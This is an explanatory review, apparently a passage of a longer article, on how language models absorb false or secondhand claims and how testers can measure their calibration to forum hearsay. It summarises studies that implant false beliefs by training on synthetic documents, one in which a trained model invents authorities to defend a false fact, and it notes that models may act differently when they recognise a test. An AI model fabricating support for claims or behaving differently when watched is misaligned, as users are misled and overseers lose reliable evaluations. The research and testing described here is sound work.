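Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, compared false facts that a model reads in its prompt with ones it learns in training. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as its source. Versions of the model trained on 10,000 documents about a false fact usually stated that fact as their own knowledge.

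Part of this difference comes from the design. The trained models had no prompt to cite as a source, and their training documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, all assumed that the fact was true. Training on a forum post with the words "my friend's cousin" might leave a model less certain.

Asking an assistant where it learned a claim may not reveal the source. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a model to treat any fact in a special part of its prompt as its own knowledge. In their examples, when given a false fact, the model invented authorities to support it and dismissed the truth as outdated. They report that models trained on a single false fact invent support in a similar way. An assistant that absorbed the story about the cousin could therefore cite a toxicology study that doesn't exist.

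People can also remember a claim but misremember where it came from, which psychologists call *source confusion*. In a related pattern, the *sleeper effect*, a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss described an early case in 1951. They had students read articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The articles attributed to trustworthy sources changed more opinions at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared, partly because agreement with the untrustworthy sources had risen.

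The comparison with models is limited because the students judged the source when they read the article, and the source's influence faded afterwards. Ordinary training has no separate step in which a model judges a post before learning from it, so the model may never have discounted the post at all.

### Teaching a model which source to trust

Models can nevertheless learn to take more from one source than from another. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) showed this with a version of the open model Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

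1. They took 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with random aliases. Cleopatra might become "xyz".
2. They wrote definitions linking aliases to people. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were meaningless six-character strings.
3. They trained the model on definitions and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about the same aliases. With the reliable tag, the answers always fitted the person in the definition. With the unreliable tag they never did, so an alias defined as Socrates might belong to someone who had lived in the UK.
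4. They trained the model on definitions of new aliases, using both tags but no questions.
5. They asked questions about the new aliases.

The model's answers followed the new definitions more often when the definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs. Nothing in the fourth step rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. It predicted the wording of both kinds of definition about equally well, so it had learned both but made more use of those tagged reliable. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning* because the model learned how much to learn from each source without direct training to do so. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers a source's reliability by comparing its statements with the rest of the training data.

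The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with size. A small model may not know enough about Socrates to tell that a definition is wrong, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a much smaller model trained from scratch on only number puzzles also showed a weak effect.

The researchers also tried a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable one. They could not explain this result, and it reversed when they combined the two training stages. The experiment therefore shows that the model learned more from definitions with the reliable tag than from those with the unreliable one. It does not show that the model learns more from a source with a good record than from a source with no record, such as most forum accounts.

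When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted the other data. It absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag. A model that had learned to favour journals over forums might absorb a journal's mistake more readily than a patient's accurate forum post.

Word order also mattered. On direct questions about names, the effect vanished when the tag came after the person's name. A model predicts each word from the ones before it, so a poster who ends with "but I only heard this from a friend" adds the warning too late to affect how the model predicts the story.

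Finally, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether the model keeps a record of a definition's source. They trained probes on its internal activity while it answered questions about an alias, to predict which tag the definition had carried. With the standard word order, the probes could not do this. Their failure doesn't prove that the information is absent, but it suggests that a model can favour a source during training without keeping a usable record of which claims came from it.

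### Newspapers, social media and the majority

The style of a real post can work in much the same way as a random tag. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained models on conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people, for example one in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of social media. Llama 2 7B gave the newspaper's version the higher probability in 60.7% of tests, and Pythia 6.9B did so in 77.3%, where 50% would mean no preference. In the Pythia family, larger models had stronger preferences. Correct spelling also raised the probability of a version.

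Li and colleagues suspected that models prefer styles that usually agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they began some biographies with the names of invented newspapers. For some people, nine other biographies agreed with one newspaper and only one agreed with its rival. The model then preferred the first newspaper's claims about other people, for whom it had one biography from each newspaper. When both newspapers had equal support, the model had almost no preference. The same method reversed the model's preference for newspaper style over novel style.

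So these models learned to trust whatever agreed with the majority, and the majority can be wrong. If most texts about a supplement repeat a myth, a model could learn to favour the sources that repeat it. Style is also easy to fake.

### Forty thousand documents about a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how firmly a model holds a false claim after training on it. They chose 24 false claims. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C). They usually trained Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including articles and textbook passages. The researchers added the same number of ordinary web pages to the training data.

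A model can repeat a sentence without using it for anything else, so Slocum and colleagues measured *belief depth*, or how closely a false fact behaves like the model's real knowledge. The table describes their main tests, with a suggested version of each for the supplement.

| Test | What Slocum and colleagues did | Version for the supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Asked for code for a smart oven | Ask for a reminder app for people who take it |
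| Consequences | Asked about heat safety in commercial bakeries | Ask which blood tests a regular user needs |
| Rough estimate | Asked for a bakery's equipment maintenance budget | Ask how many of a million users go to hospital each year |
| Self-scrutiny | Told the model that its training had included something false | Warn it that rumours may have shaped its view |
| Debate | Had a second model argue against the claim over four turns | Have a second model argue that the supplement is safe |
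| Internal activity | Used probes to see whether the claim looked like a true statement | Do the same, if the model's weights are available |

The trained model did well on most of these tests unless the claim was absurd. It used the false facts in practical tasks and defended them in debates. Longer reasoning didn't help. When the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on false facts and made it reason for longer, it reversed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. Telling an assistant to think harder about the supplement may therefore do little if the mistake is in its weights.

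A single question can mislead a tester. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. Similarly, an assistant might call the story about the supplement an unproven rumour and still add a liver warning to the reminder app.

### When credibility and disclaimers made no difference

Slocum and colleagues then rewrote the documents to see whether the apparent source mattered. They attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, to fictional ones, or to no one. The source made no difference to how strongly the model believed the claims. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, mostly when the model had to choose between two technical accounts. That rewrite also made the documents more generic, so the everyday language may not be what lowered belief.

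Disclaimers were surprisingly weak. The researchers began each document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. Both versions reduced belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. The model easily recognised that such a document was false when asked whether it was trustworthy, but apparently didn't use this ability during training.

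These findings need not contradict those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, because the experiments tested different things. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the tag predicted whether a definition would fit other documents, so using the tag could improve the model's predictions. In the credibility test, all the documents about a claim agreed, and each version of them went into a separate training run. The model never saw a famous institution and an unknown one disagree, so using the source would not have improved its predictions.

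The amount of text may also have hidden a small effect of credibility. Slocum and colleagues used several times as many documents as most claims needed, so credibility could add little. A better test would be to train one model on conflicting claims from credible and doubtful sources, with just enough documents for it to form some belief.

The disclaimers' weak effect is consistent with the results of a smaller experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model linked aliases to names more strongly after "is" than after "is not", but the choice of tag made no difference on questions about the person, such as which country they had lived in.

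The most likely explanation is that a source label affects learning when the model has learned from other training text how reliable that label is, and that a model can learn a claim from enough agreeing text whatever its label. None of these experiments used the huge, messy collections of text that developers use to train commercial models. It is still unknown whether such a model absorbs less from Reddit than from a medical journal, though developers could add source labels on purpose.

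### A viral story and a story posted once

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Absurd claims needed more, and training more easily implanted claims that were more plausible to the model beforehand. A story that an herbal capsule damaged someone's liver is quite plausible, so it would probably need fewer documents than a false law of gravity.

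These numbers don't give a threshold for forum posts. Half of the documents in the experiment were about the false fact, whereas 5 million tokens would be one part in 3 million of the roughly 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3. The experiment also added the false fact after the model's main training, when it had already learned most of its information.

The number of exact copies of the supplement post may matter less than it seems, because developers usually remove duplicate pages before training. Any copies that remain can still have an effect. When Slocum and colleagues repeated a small set of documents many times, models absorbed plausible claims about as well as they did from a large set.

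Retellings in new words are harder to remove than exact copies and may do more harm. With the total fixed at 40,000 texts, paraphrases of one text worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked the model about the claim directly. But varied documents made the model much more likely to use the claim in other tasks. If the story about the cousin spreads to news sites, law firms' pages and advice columns, a model could start to treat the danger as general knowledge, even though every version describes the same patient.

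Articles debunking the story could add to the problem, since they repeat it. The disclaimer results suggest that a warning at the top may not be enough. But a real debunking argues against the claim throughout, which Slocum and colleagues did not test.

A story that appears once in training will probably not give the model a detectable belief. If few other people mention the brand, the post could be much of what the model reads about it, but models recall rare facts poorly. If a user asks about the supplement, the assistant will most likely rely on what it learned about herbal products in general. That can be a sensible base rate, but the user may mistake it for knowledge of this brand.

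A tester can check whether an assistant's warning about a product comes from a secondhand forum story in its training data. The tester turns off web search and asks the same question about a similar product with an invented name. If the assistant gives the same warning, it probably didn't come from the story. A true early report of a new harm would leave as little trace in the weights as that story, so an assistant could use the report only by retrieving the post.

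## Measuring calibration on secondhand stories

Most of the experiments described so far can show that a model reacts to something it should ignore, such as a second copy of a post, but they can't show how much weight a real secondhand story deserves, because nobody knows how often forum posters are right. A tester can avoid this problem by inventing the cases and stating how reliable each person in them is. The test below needs only a model, a list of invented cases and a spreadsheet.

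### Building the cases

Each case begins with notes that the model should accept as true. For the supplement post, they might read:

> A clinic saw 1,000 patients with yellow eyes, and 50 of them had lost liver function. Each patient told a friend how things turned out. Of those who had lost liver function, 90% said so, and 10% of the others wrongly said they had lost it too. The friend told another person, who always wrote about it on a forum. The friend and the forum poster each repeated what they heard correctly 90% of the time and got it backwards the rest of the time. Dramatic posts were right exactly as often as plain ones.

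The word "always" removes the selection problem because a post appears whatever happened. The last sentence means that vivid writing is not evidence, so any effect it has is a mistake. The tester then changes one feature of the post at a time. The correct shifts in the table follow from the formulas for retold reports.

| Feature | Versions | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Vividness | Plain or vivid | No difference |
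| Retellings | None, one or two | Log-odds rise by 2.197, 1.516 or 1.131 |
| Second report | A copy, or the sister's own reading of the hospital chart | The copy adds nothing, and the sister adds 2.197 if she is as reliable as the cousin |
| Source type | Username, named nurse or local newspaper, with the same stated error rates | No difference |

The cases should cover several subjects, such as landlords and phone batteries, and use invented brands. Otherwise the model may add what it already knows about herbal products and livers.

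A test of vividness could use two versions of the same post. The plain one might say that the cousin's eyes turned yellow and the cousin spent a night in the emergency room. The vivid one could describe egg-yolk eyes in a bathroom mirror and a sleepless night under strip lights. Someone who hasn't seen the pair before should list the facts in each version, and the tester should keep only pairs whose lists match. In *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026), models judged social situations better when the stories had more detail, and their average gap from a human baseline shrank from 14.1 to 11.0 points. The added detail in those stories was evidence, so the models were right to use it.

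A language model can draft the vivid versions, but a person should check them. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) had models rewrite arguments in several emotional styles. Only Qwen3-32B preserved the reasoning perfectly when told to use vivid language, though most models did so in the other styles. Rewriting an argument as a story also added 24.5 tokens on average, so the plain version needs dull filler to match the length.

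### Asking before and after

The tester asks twice for the probability that the cousin lost liver function, first with only the notes and then with the notes and the post. These should be separate requests, because a model that can see its first answer may stay close to it.

The first answer should be 5%. If it is 12%, the model has misread the notes or added outside knowledge, and its second answer will be hard to interpret. Most models should pass this check. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) found that all 16 models tested repeated a rate correctly when the scenario stated it.

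Another check from the same study is to ask the model separately for the probability that the cousin did *not* lose liver function. The two answers should add up to 100%. In 60 everyday scenarios with no stated rates, the models' average sums ranged from 7.7 points below 100 to 16.6 points above it. Cho and Koshiyama call a sum above 100 optimism and a sum below 100 pessimism. But the sum shows only that a model is inconsistent, not which outcome it favours. A model that gives success 70% and failure 50% gets the same score as one that gives success 50% and failure 70%.

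Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds. The simplest solution is to decide beforehand to count them as 0.5% and 99.5%. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, instead asked for five estimates with weights and averaged them. This made extreme answers less common in all 15 model setups but usually also made the answers respond less to new information.

Jhang's main experiment is the closest published test of secondhand wording. Models estimated the probability of a statement before and after reading one new sentence, introduced either by "Here is something else you learned" or by "Someone said that". The new sentence moved their answers in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of the 15 setups, the "someone said" wording reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points. In several setups it also made the models move in the wrong direction more often, which wouldn't be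 explained by their simply giving the sentence less weight. The dataset records only whether each sentence should raise or lower the probability, so Jhang could not tell whether the models discounted the "someone said" sentences too little or too much.

### The measures

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The first two measures are:

shift = log-odds after the post − log-odds before it

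weight ratio = model's shift / correct shift

A weight ratio of 1 is correct. A higher ratio means the model gives the story too much weight, and a lower one means too little. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) also measures shifts from a model's own starting point, but in decibans. The cousin's own report would be worth about 9.5 decibans.

Suppose a model moves from 5% to 32% after reading the supplement post, which two people have relayed. Its log-odds shift is 2.197, while the correct shift is ln 3.10, or 1.131. The weight ratio is 2.197 / 1.131, or about 1.9. A shift of 2.197 would be right if the cousin had told the model directly, so this model has not discounted the story for either retelling.

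The other measures are:

- *Vividness effect*: the shift for the vivid version minus the shift for the plain version. It should be zero.
- *Selectivity*: the shift for a reliable story minus the shift for an unreliable one. If the poster in the unreliable version repeats stories correctly only half the time, that post is worthless and its correct shift is zero. A prompt that makes the model distrust both stories equally leaves selectivity unchanged. A good one lowers the shift for the bad story and leaves the shift for the good one alone.
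- *Attribution retention*: the share of free-text answers that still make clear that there is one report and that the poster did not witness the event. The grader should not know which version the model read.
- *Brier score*: the average of (credence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better.
- *Calibration error*: the average gap between stated credence and the share of claims that are true, after sorting the answers into groups with similar credences.

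Calibration error is misleading by itself. A model that ignores every post and gives all 1,000 patients a 5% probability has a calibration error of zero, because 5% of them lost liver function. Its Brier score is 0.048. A model that uses the posts correctly scores 0.044, which is only slightly better because a story that two people have relayed carries little information. A model that assigns a 32% probability whenever a post reports lost liver function, and the correct probability otherwise, scores 0.053. Giving these posts about twice their proper weight is therefore worse than ignoring them.

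### Why one level of reliability is not enough

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) compares models' shifts with the correct ones at several levels of reliability. The researchers gave two very small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, multiple-choice questions with four options and a prediction from an outside source. The prompt stated how often the source was right and that its mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options. If r is the source's accuracy, the correct shift is ln(3r / (1 − r)). The researchers estimated each model's probabilities by asking the same question hundreds of times and counting its answers. The weight ratios below are the models' average shifts divided by the correct ones.

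| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Qwen's shift | Qwen's weight ratio | Gemma's shift | Gemma's weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | Undefined | 1.59 | Undefined |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 2.6 | 1.61 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.5 | 1.68 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.0 | 1.91 | 0.5 |

Qwen shifted by 2.70 even when the source was 25% accurate, no better than a random guess. A test using only the 95% source would have missed this, because Qwen looked perfectly calibrated there. Gemma barely responded to the stated accuracy, so it overtrusted poor sources and undertrusted good ones. Selectivity, the increase in shift from the 25% source to the 95% source, was 1.29 for Qwen and 0.32 for Gemma, when it should have been 4.04.

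Large models may do much better, but any test needs at least one worthless story and one good one. The tester should plot the model's shifts against the correct shifts before averaging any ratios.

### How many pairs of stories

Suppose the tester wants to detect a vividness effect of 0.2 log-odds, which would turn a correct answer of 14% into about 17%. Suppose also that the difference between the vivid and plain shifts varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs is:

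n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 1 / 0.2)² = 14² = 196

Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many pairs, or 784. The pairs have to be different stories, because running one pair 196 times would show only how the model responds to that pair.

A result near zero from 196 pairs doesn't prove that vividness has no effect, since the margin of error is about 0.14. The tester also needs to know how much a neutral paraphrase changes the model's answers. *Same Answer, Different Future* measured this by describing the same coin tosses in four ways. Qwen3-8B's estimate of the number of heads in the next 100 tosses differed by about 5 between wordings. If vividness changes the answers no more than a neutral paraphrase does, there is little reason to worry about vividness in particular.

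### Credible sources, anonymous blogs and lucky guesses

*From Evidence to Belief* shows that a model's stated credences can hide a story's effect on its answers. The researchers had GPT-4o write pairs of evidence for 1,095 science questions. Both pieces in a pair supported the correct answer, but one was meant to be stronger. In one set of pairs, the stronger piece came from a highly credible source, such as a peer-reviewed study, and the weaker one from a source like an anonymous blog. In another, the stronger piece was detailed and the weaker one general. A third set varied how recent the evidence was, and a fourth varied whether it came from an experiment or a witness.

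The study measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model stated, the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, and how often it gave its most common answer when asked repeatedly. The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 200 questions. Accuracy and calibration error are for the stated probabilities.

| Evidence | Stated confidence | Word probability | Repeated answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
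|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible source | 98.1% | 94.4% | 97.4% | 86.5% | 11.9 points |
| Doubtful source | 82.2% | 95.5% | 98.6% | 85.5% | 6.5 points |
| Detailed | 97.6% | 94.7% | 97.8% | 79.5% | 18.1 points |
| General | 94.4% | 94.2% | 98.1% | 87.0% | 8.4 points |

The doubtful source lowered the model's stated confidence by 16 points, but it did not lower the other two measures and hardly changed accuracy. Detailed evidence made the model slightly more confident and less accurate, perhaps because the answer was harder to pick out.

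For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, stronger evidence significantly raised stated confidence (p = 0.015) but not accuracy (p = 0.486). This is only weak evidence that accuracy stayed the same, because the researchers tested a handful of averages instead of individual answers and pooled all four kinds of evidence. Both models are also long out of date. Because both pieces of evidence always supported the right answer, the study can't show whether a model would have rejected a false claim from the blog.

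Another part of the study, closer to forum hearsay, used stories in which someone reached the right answer by luck. In one example, a person at a trivia night guesses "hemoglobin" after overhearing the word at the gym. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 67.0% of the science questions correctly with no evidence, 84.1% with the textbook explanation and 85.4% with a lucky guess. Its stated confidence was 85.1%, 94.3% and 83.5%, respectively. The lucky guesses improved accuracy as much as the textbook did, but stated confidence was slightly lower than with no evidence. A tester who looked only at stated confidence would have concluded that the stories had almost no influence.

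A test should therefore also record how the model uses a story. In a separate request, the tester can ask the model whether the user should keep taking the capsules, or have it write the full reply. This also helps catch cases, like those found earlier, where a model identifies the better source but doesn't use it.

### How firmly a model holds its answer

Two people can both put the chance of heads at 50%, one after two tosses and the other after 40. If they start with no idea how biased the coin is and the next toss is heads, the first should move to 60% and the second to only about 51%. *Same Answer, Different Future* calls the current estimate the *content* of a belief. Its *weight* is the number of new observations the belief is worth. (The weight ratio, by contrast, measures how much a model's credence moves because of one story.)

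The researchers showed nine open-weight models 64 coin tosses, either written out one by one or summarised as a count. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how far the old and new proportions of heads each influenced the final estimate:

weight = 16 × (influence of the old proportion / influence of the new proportion)

An ideal reasoner gives the old tosses four times the influence of the new ones, so the weight is 64. The table shows the weights for four of the models under two questions that should give the same result.

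| Model | Heads in next 100 tosses: written out | Heads in next 100 tosses: count | Chance of heads on next toss: written out | Chance of heads on next toss: count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The largest models gave weights no closer to 64 than the smallest did. Reasoning before answering helped a great deal. The three models tested this way wrote out the old and new counts and added them up, and their weights were then between 58 and 67. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were close to 64 for both counts and written-out tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave counts only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave written-out tosses.

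The researchers also had a source state the coin's chance of heads, and told the models that the source's past reports had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. An ideal reasoner would discount the less reliable source at once and drop its claim sooner when new tosses contradicted it. Of the six models tested, only Qwen3-32B did both, and Llama 3.1 8B did neither. But Qwen3-32B's estimate still moved 82% as far as the less reliable source's figures did, whereas the study's ideal reasoner would have moved only 55% as far.

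For the supplement post, weight matters most for the third claim, about how common the harm is. Suppose a model estimates that 3% of users suffer liver injury, once after reading a few posts and once after reading a trial of 5,000 people. The tester then adds a report of no injuries among 300 users. This should sharply lower the estimate based on the posts but barely change the one based on the trial. The claim that the cousin lost liver function is different because it is either true or false. A model that gives this claim a 14% probability should respond to an independent blood test in the same way however it reached that number. If it responds less after a vivid post than after a plain one, vividness has made the belief harder to correct, which the first answer alone wouldn't show.

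### Layout, averages and missing answers

Some models respond to layout as strongly as to evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, 16 new tosses affected Llama 3.1 8B's prediction of the next toss when they started on a new line, but had no effect when they continued the old line. The tester should keep the layout the same in every version and put the post before the notes in half of the cases. When a case includes two posts, each should come first equally often.

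An average can also hide poor calibration. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, had models judge a stranger who drew a coloured chip from one of two urns and reported its colour. The stranger told the truth 80% of the time, but the models had to estimate this themselves. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra put the stranger's reliability at 50%, which would make the report worthless, in 39% of sessions and at 100% in another 59%. Its answers average about 80%, so the model looks well calibrated even though it hardly ever gave a figure near 80%. A histogram would show the answers clustered at 50% and 100%.

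Arnold and colleagues also found that describing the source changed how often models treated the report as worthless by answering 50%, even when the only detail was that the person was left-handed. With high reasoning effort, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna gave this answer for 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white. In its other answers, it trusted the Black reporters slightly more. A test that varies source type should therefore include an irrelevant description for comparison, report the share of 50% answers separately, and count refusals. A safety filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 in 54% of sessions, and more often when the reporter was Black, so leaving those sessions out would hide part of the difference.

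### When the model recognises a test

Notes that state a 90% hit rate look like a statistics exercise, and models have read many of those. A model might calculate the right answer and still overreact to the same post when a worried user pastes it into a chat. The tester should run a second version that leaves out the error rates and puts the post inside an ordinary question. Without the rates there is no correct shift to compare against, so the tester can't calculate the weight ratio. But adding an exact copy of the post should still not shift the model's answer, and a more vivid version with the same facts should shift it little. If an effect appears only in the second version, the first version mostly tested arithmetic.

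Varying the numbers and mixing in ordinary questions also helps. The tester can separately ask the model whether each prompt looks like a test, then compare the results for prompts that do and don't. This is only a rough check, because a model may behave differently in a test without saying that it has recognised one.

### Stories whose truth is never settled

Invented cases can test whether a model follows the reliability rates it is given. Testing whether its own assumptions about real forum posters are right requires real stories with known outcomes. These are hard to find because most forum stories, such as one about a cousin's hospital stay, are never checked against records.

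Rumours that were later resolved are a partial substitute. The public PHEME dataset contains 330 Twitter conversations about rumours during news events. Journalists judged 159 of the rumours true and 68 false, and left 103 unverified, which should not be counted as false. One source for causal claims is the US Food and Drug Administration's quarterly lists of possible drug risks, drawn from its side-effect reports. The agency later notes whether it took action or decided that none was needed. The WEB-RADR project's lists of label changes and validated signals are less useful by themselves because they contain only accepted problems, so a model that accepted every claim would score well.

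No one knows the correct shift for any single real story, but the tester can estimate whether a model's shifts are too large overall. This means finding the number b that makes the following formula predict the outcomes best:

corrected log-odds = log-odds before the story + b × model's shift

If b is 1, the shifts are about the right size. The model in the worked example has a weight ratio of 1.9, so its b would be about 0.5, and halving its shifts would improve its predictions. This works only if the model's credences before the stories are reasonable. It also takes many cases, because even for a perfectly calibrated model, the share of true claims among 100 that it rates at 30% can easily be anywhere from 21% to 39%.

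The model may also have learned a resolved story's outcome in training, so the best test cases are ones that investigators settled after its training data ends. Investigators choose serious and plausible reports, so a model that does well on these may still be wrong about a typical post.

A small experiment could produce better data. Volunteers with medical letters or repair invoices would each tell a friend what happened, the friend would tell someone else, and that person would write a forum post. The researchers could then compare each post with the original document and count how often each retelling changed the story. Participants would know that someone was going to check, so their posts would probably be more accurate than ordinary forum posts. But the error rates would come from real retellings, unlike the 90% in the invented notes.

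## Training and prompting a model to weigh stories better

If tests show that a model gives the supplement post too much weight, its developer can change the text it trains on, fine-tune the finished model or change the prompt. Changing the training text usually means training a new model, while rewriting a prompt takes an afternoon. Several published experiments cover parts of the task of weighing a secondhand story, but none covers all of it.

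### Leaving forum text out

The bluntest option is to remove forums from the training data. The best argument for this comes from *Physics of Language Models*, in which Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much information small models can store. They trained the models on short biographies of fictional people, showing each person's facts 100 times. When they added enough junk to make up seven-eighths of the training text, the models' capacity for the biographical facts fell by a factor of up to 20.

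The junk also consisted of biographies, covering 100 million people, so any one person would rarely appear twice in training. By that standard, a true early report of a liver injury is junk, because hardly anyone has repeated it yet. Junk that kept repeating the same 1,000 people did not harm the model's learning of useful facts. Removing a popular myth would therefore free little room for other knowledge, and the reason to remove it is that the model might learn it as true.

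No published study seems to have trained one model with forum text and another without it, then compared how they treat secondhand claims. The closest evidence is a side comparison by Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on ordinary web text, and another on the 70% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest. The second model's average score on ten tests was only slightly higher (56.0 versus 55.7). It did better on questions that invite common misconceptions (37.8 versus 35.2) and worse on questions about social situations (52.4 versus 54.2). Each score comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be noise.

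The same classifier had already filtered the web text once, so a second pass had less to improve. Its developers also included popular posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum in their examples of good text, so its scores don't simply separate forum posts from good writing.

A model trained without forum text would lose the early reports that institutions miss. It would probably also get less practice at reading forums, where a reply such as "what else was your cousin taking?" can matter more than the post. It would still need that skill, because retrieval would put forum posts in its prompt.

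Removing duplicates loses less information. But Schuster and colleagues warn that it is hard to do in a realistic retrieval system, and that a program shouldn't do it without considering the source. To avoid losing a witness, a program could merge the copies but record which accounts posted them and any details that appear in only one copy.

### Labelling text with its source

A developer can instead keep the forum text and tell the model where it came from. Gao and colleagues call their version *metadata conditioning*. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with its site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, which the model reads but doesn't have to predict. The last 10% uses documents without addresses, so the model also works without them. Without this last stage, the average score on questions given without an address fell to 50.3.

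With both stages, a model trained on 160 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. The labels also affected its answers. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

Other results cast doubt on whether the model has learned whom to trust. Replacing every address with a random string worked just as well, which is possible if the model learns each site's quality from its text. Labels that described a document's topic worked almost as well, although a topic gives no information about who wrote the document. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful groups of documents, or that the labels may just help it organise what it reads.

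Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment supports the idea of priority. When they put a special token at the start of every useful biography, the 20-fold loss shrank to twofold, and with 300 exposures to each fact instead of 100, it disappeared. Nobody told the models what the token meant. However, the "useful" facts were the ones repeated often, so a forum whose members keep repeating one myth might get the same priority. The experiment also measured only what the models stored, not whether they treated it as true.

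Broad labels on training documents seem to help little. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that including web addresses sped up training while quality scores and topics did not, and that the benefit appeared only with longer prompts. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that a three-level quality score still made no difference, but a score with at least ten times as many levels let a model reach in 60 billion tokens the performance that normally took 100 billion. The scores rated how educational a page was, not whether it was true. Still, marking documents only as "reliable" or "unreliable" would probably not help much.

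### Getting a model to name its source

A label before the text helps a model predict the text from the source. To report where it learned a claim, a model must do the reverse and recall the source from the claim. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a model to do this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They gave each of 100,000 invented documents an identifier and continued training a model with 1.1 billion parameters on them. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions and cite the right identifier.

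The model's ability to cite documents depended heavily on where the identifier appeared. When it appeared once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model could rarely cite documents from the other half. When it followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. Repeating the identifier this way added about 80% more tokens to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A version with less overhead put the identifier once at the end and had the model recite the rest of the document before citing it, which gave reasonable results.

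These conditions were much easier than those on a forum. Each fact appeared in only one document, whereas the story about the cousin might appear in nine. The researchers also forced the model to choose an existing identifier, so it could not answer that it didn't know. To save money, Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only reliable sources such as Wikipedia. That would leave out secondhand stories, whose origin users most need to know.

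*DebugLM* (2026) reports a much higher average accuracy, above 95%, for models that tag each answer with the name of the dataset it came from. But the datasets covered very different subjects, including medical conversations, invented authors and hazardous knowledge. A small separate classifier did just as well, and a simple comparison of wording reached 94%. The models may therefore have recognised the subject of an answer without keeping any record of its origin. A harder test would use a journal article and a forum thread that make the same claim about the same capsules.

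Even if a model could perfectly cite the forum post behind a claim, it would still need to weigh that post as evidence.

### Training a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues found that 13 models switched to a social media user's claim when it appeared twice. They also tried to train one of these models, Gemma 3 4B, not to do this. They used a form of *distillation*, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Here both start as the same model, but the teacher stays fixed while the student gets a small set of extra adjustable weights.

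Each training example has two versions. One contains two conflicting tables from different sources, and the other contains the same tables with one of them repeated. The teacher sees only the version without the repeat. The student sees both, and training reduces this loss:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repeat, student without repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repeat, student with repeat)

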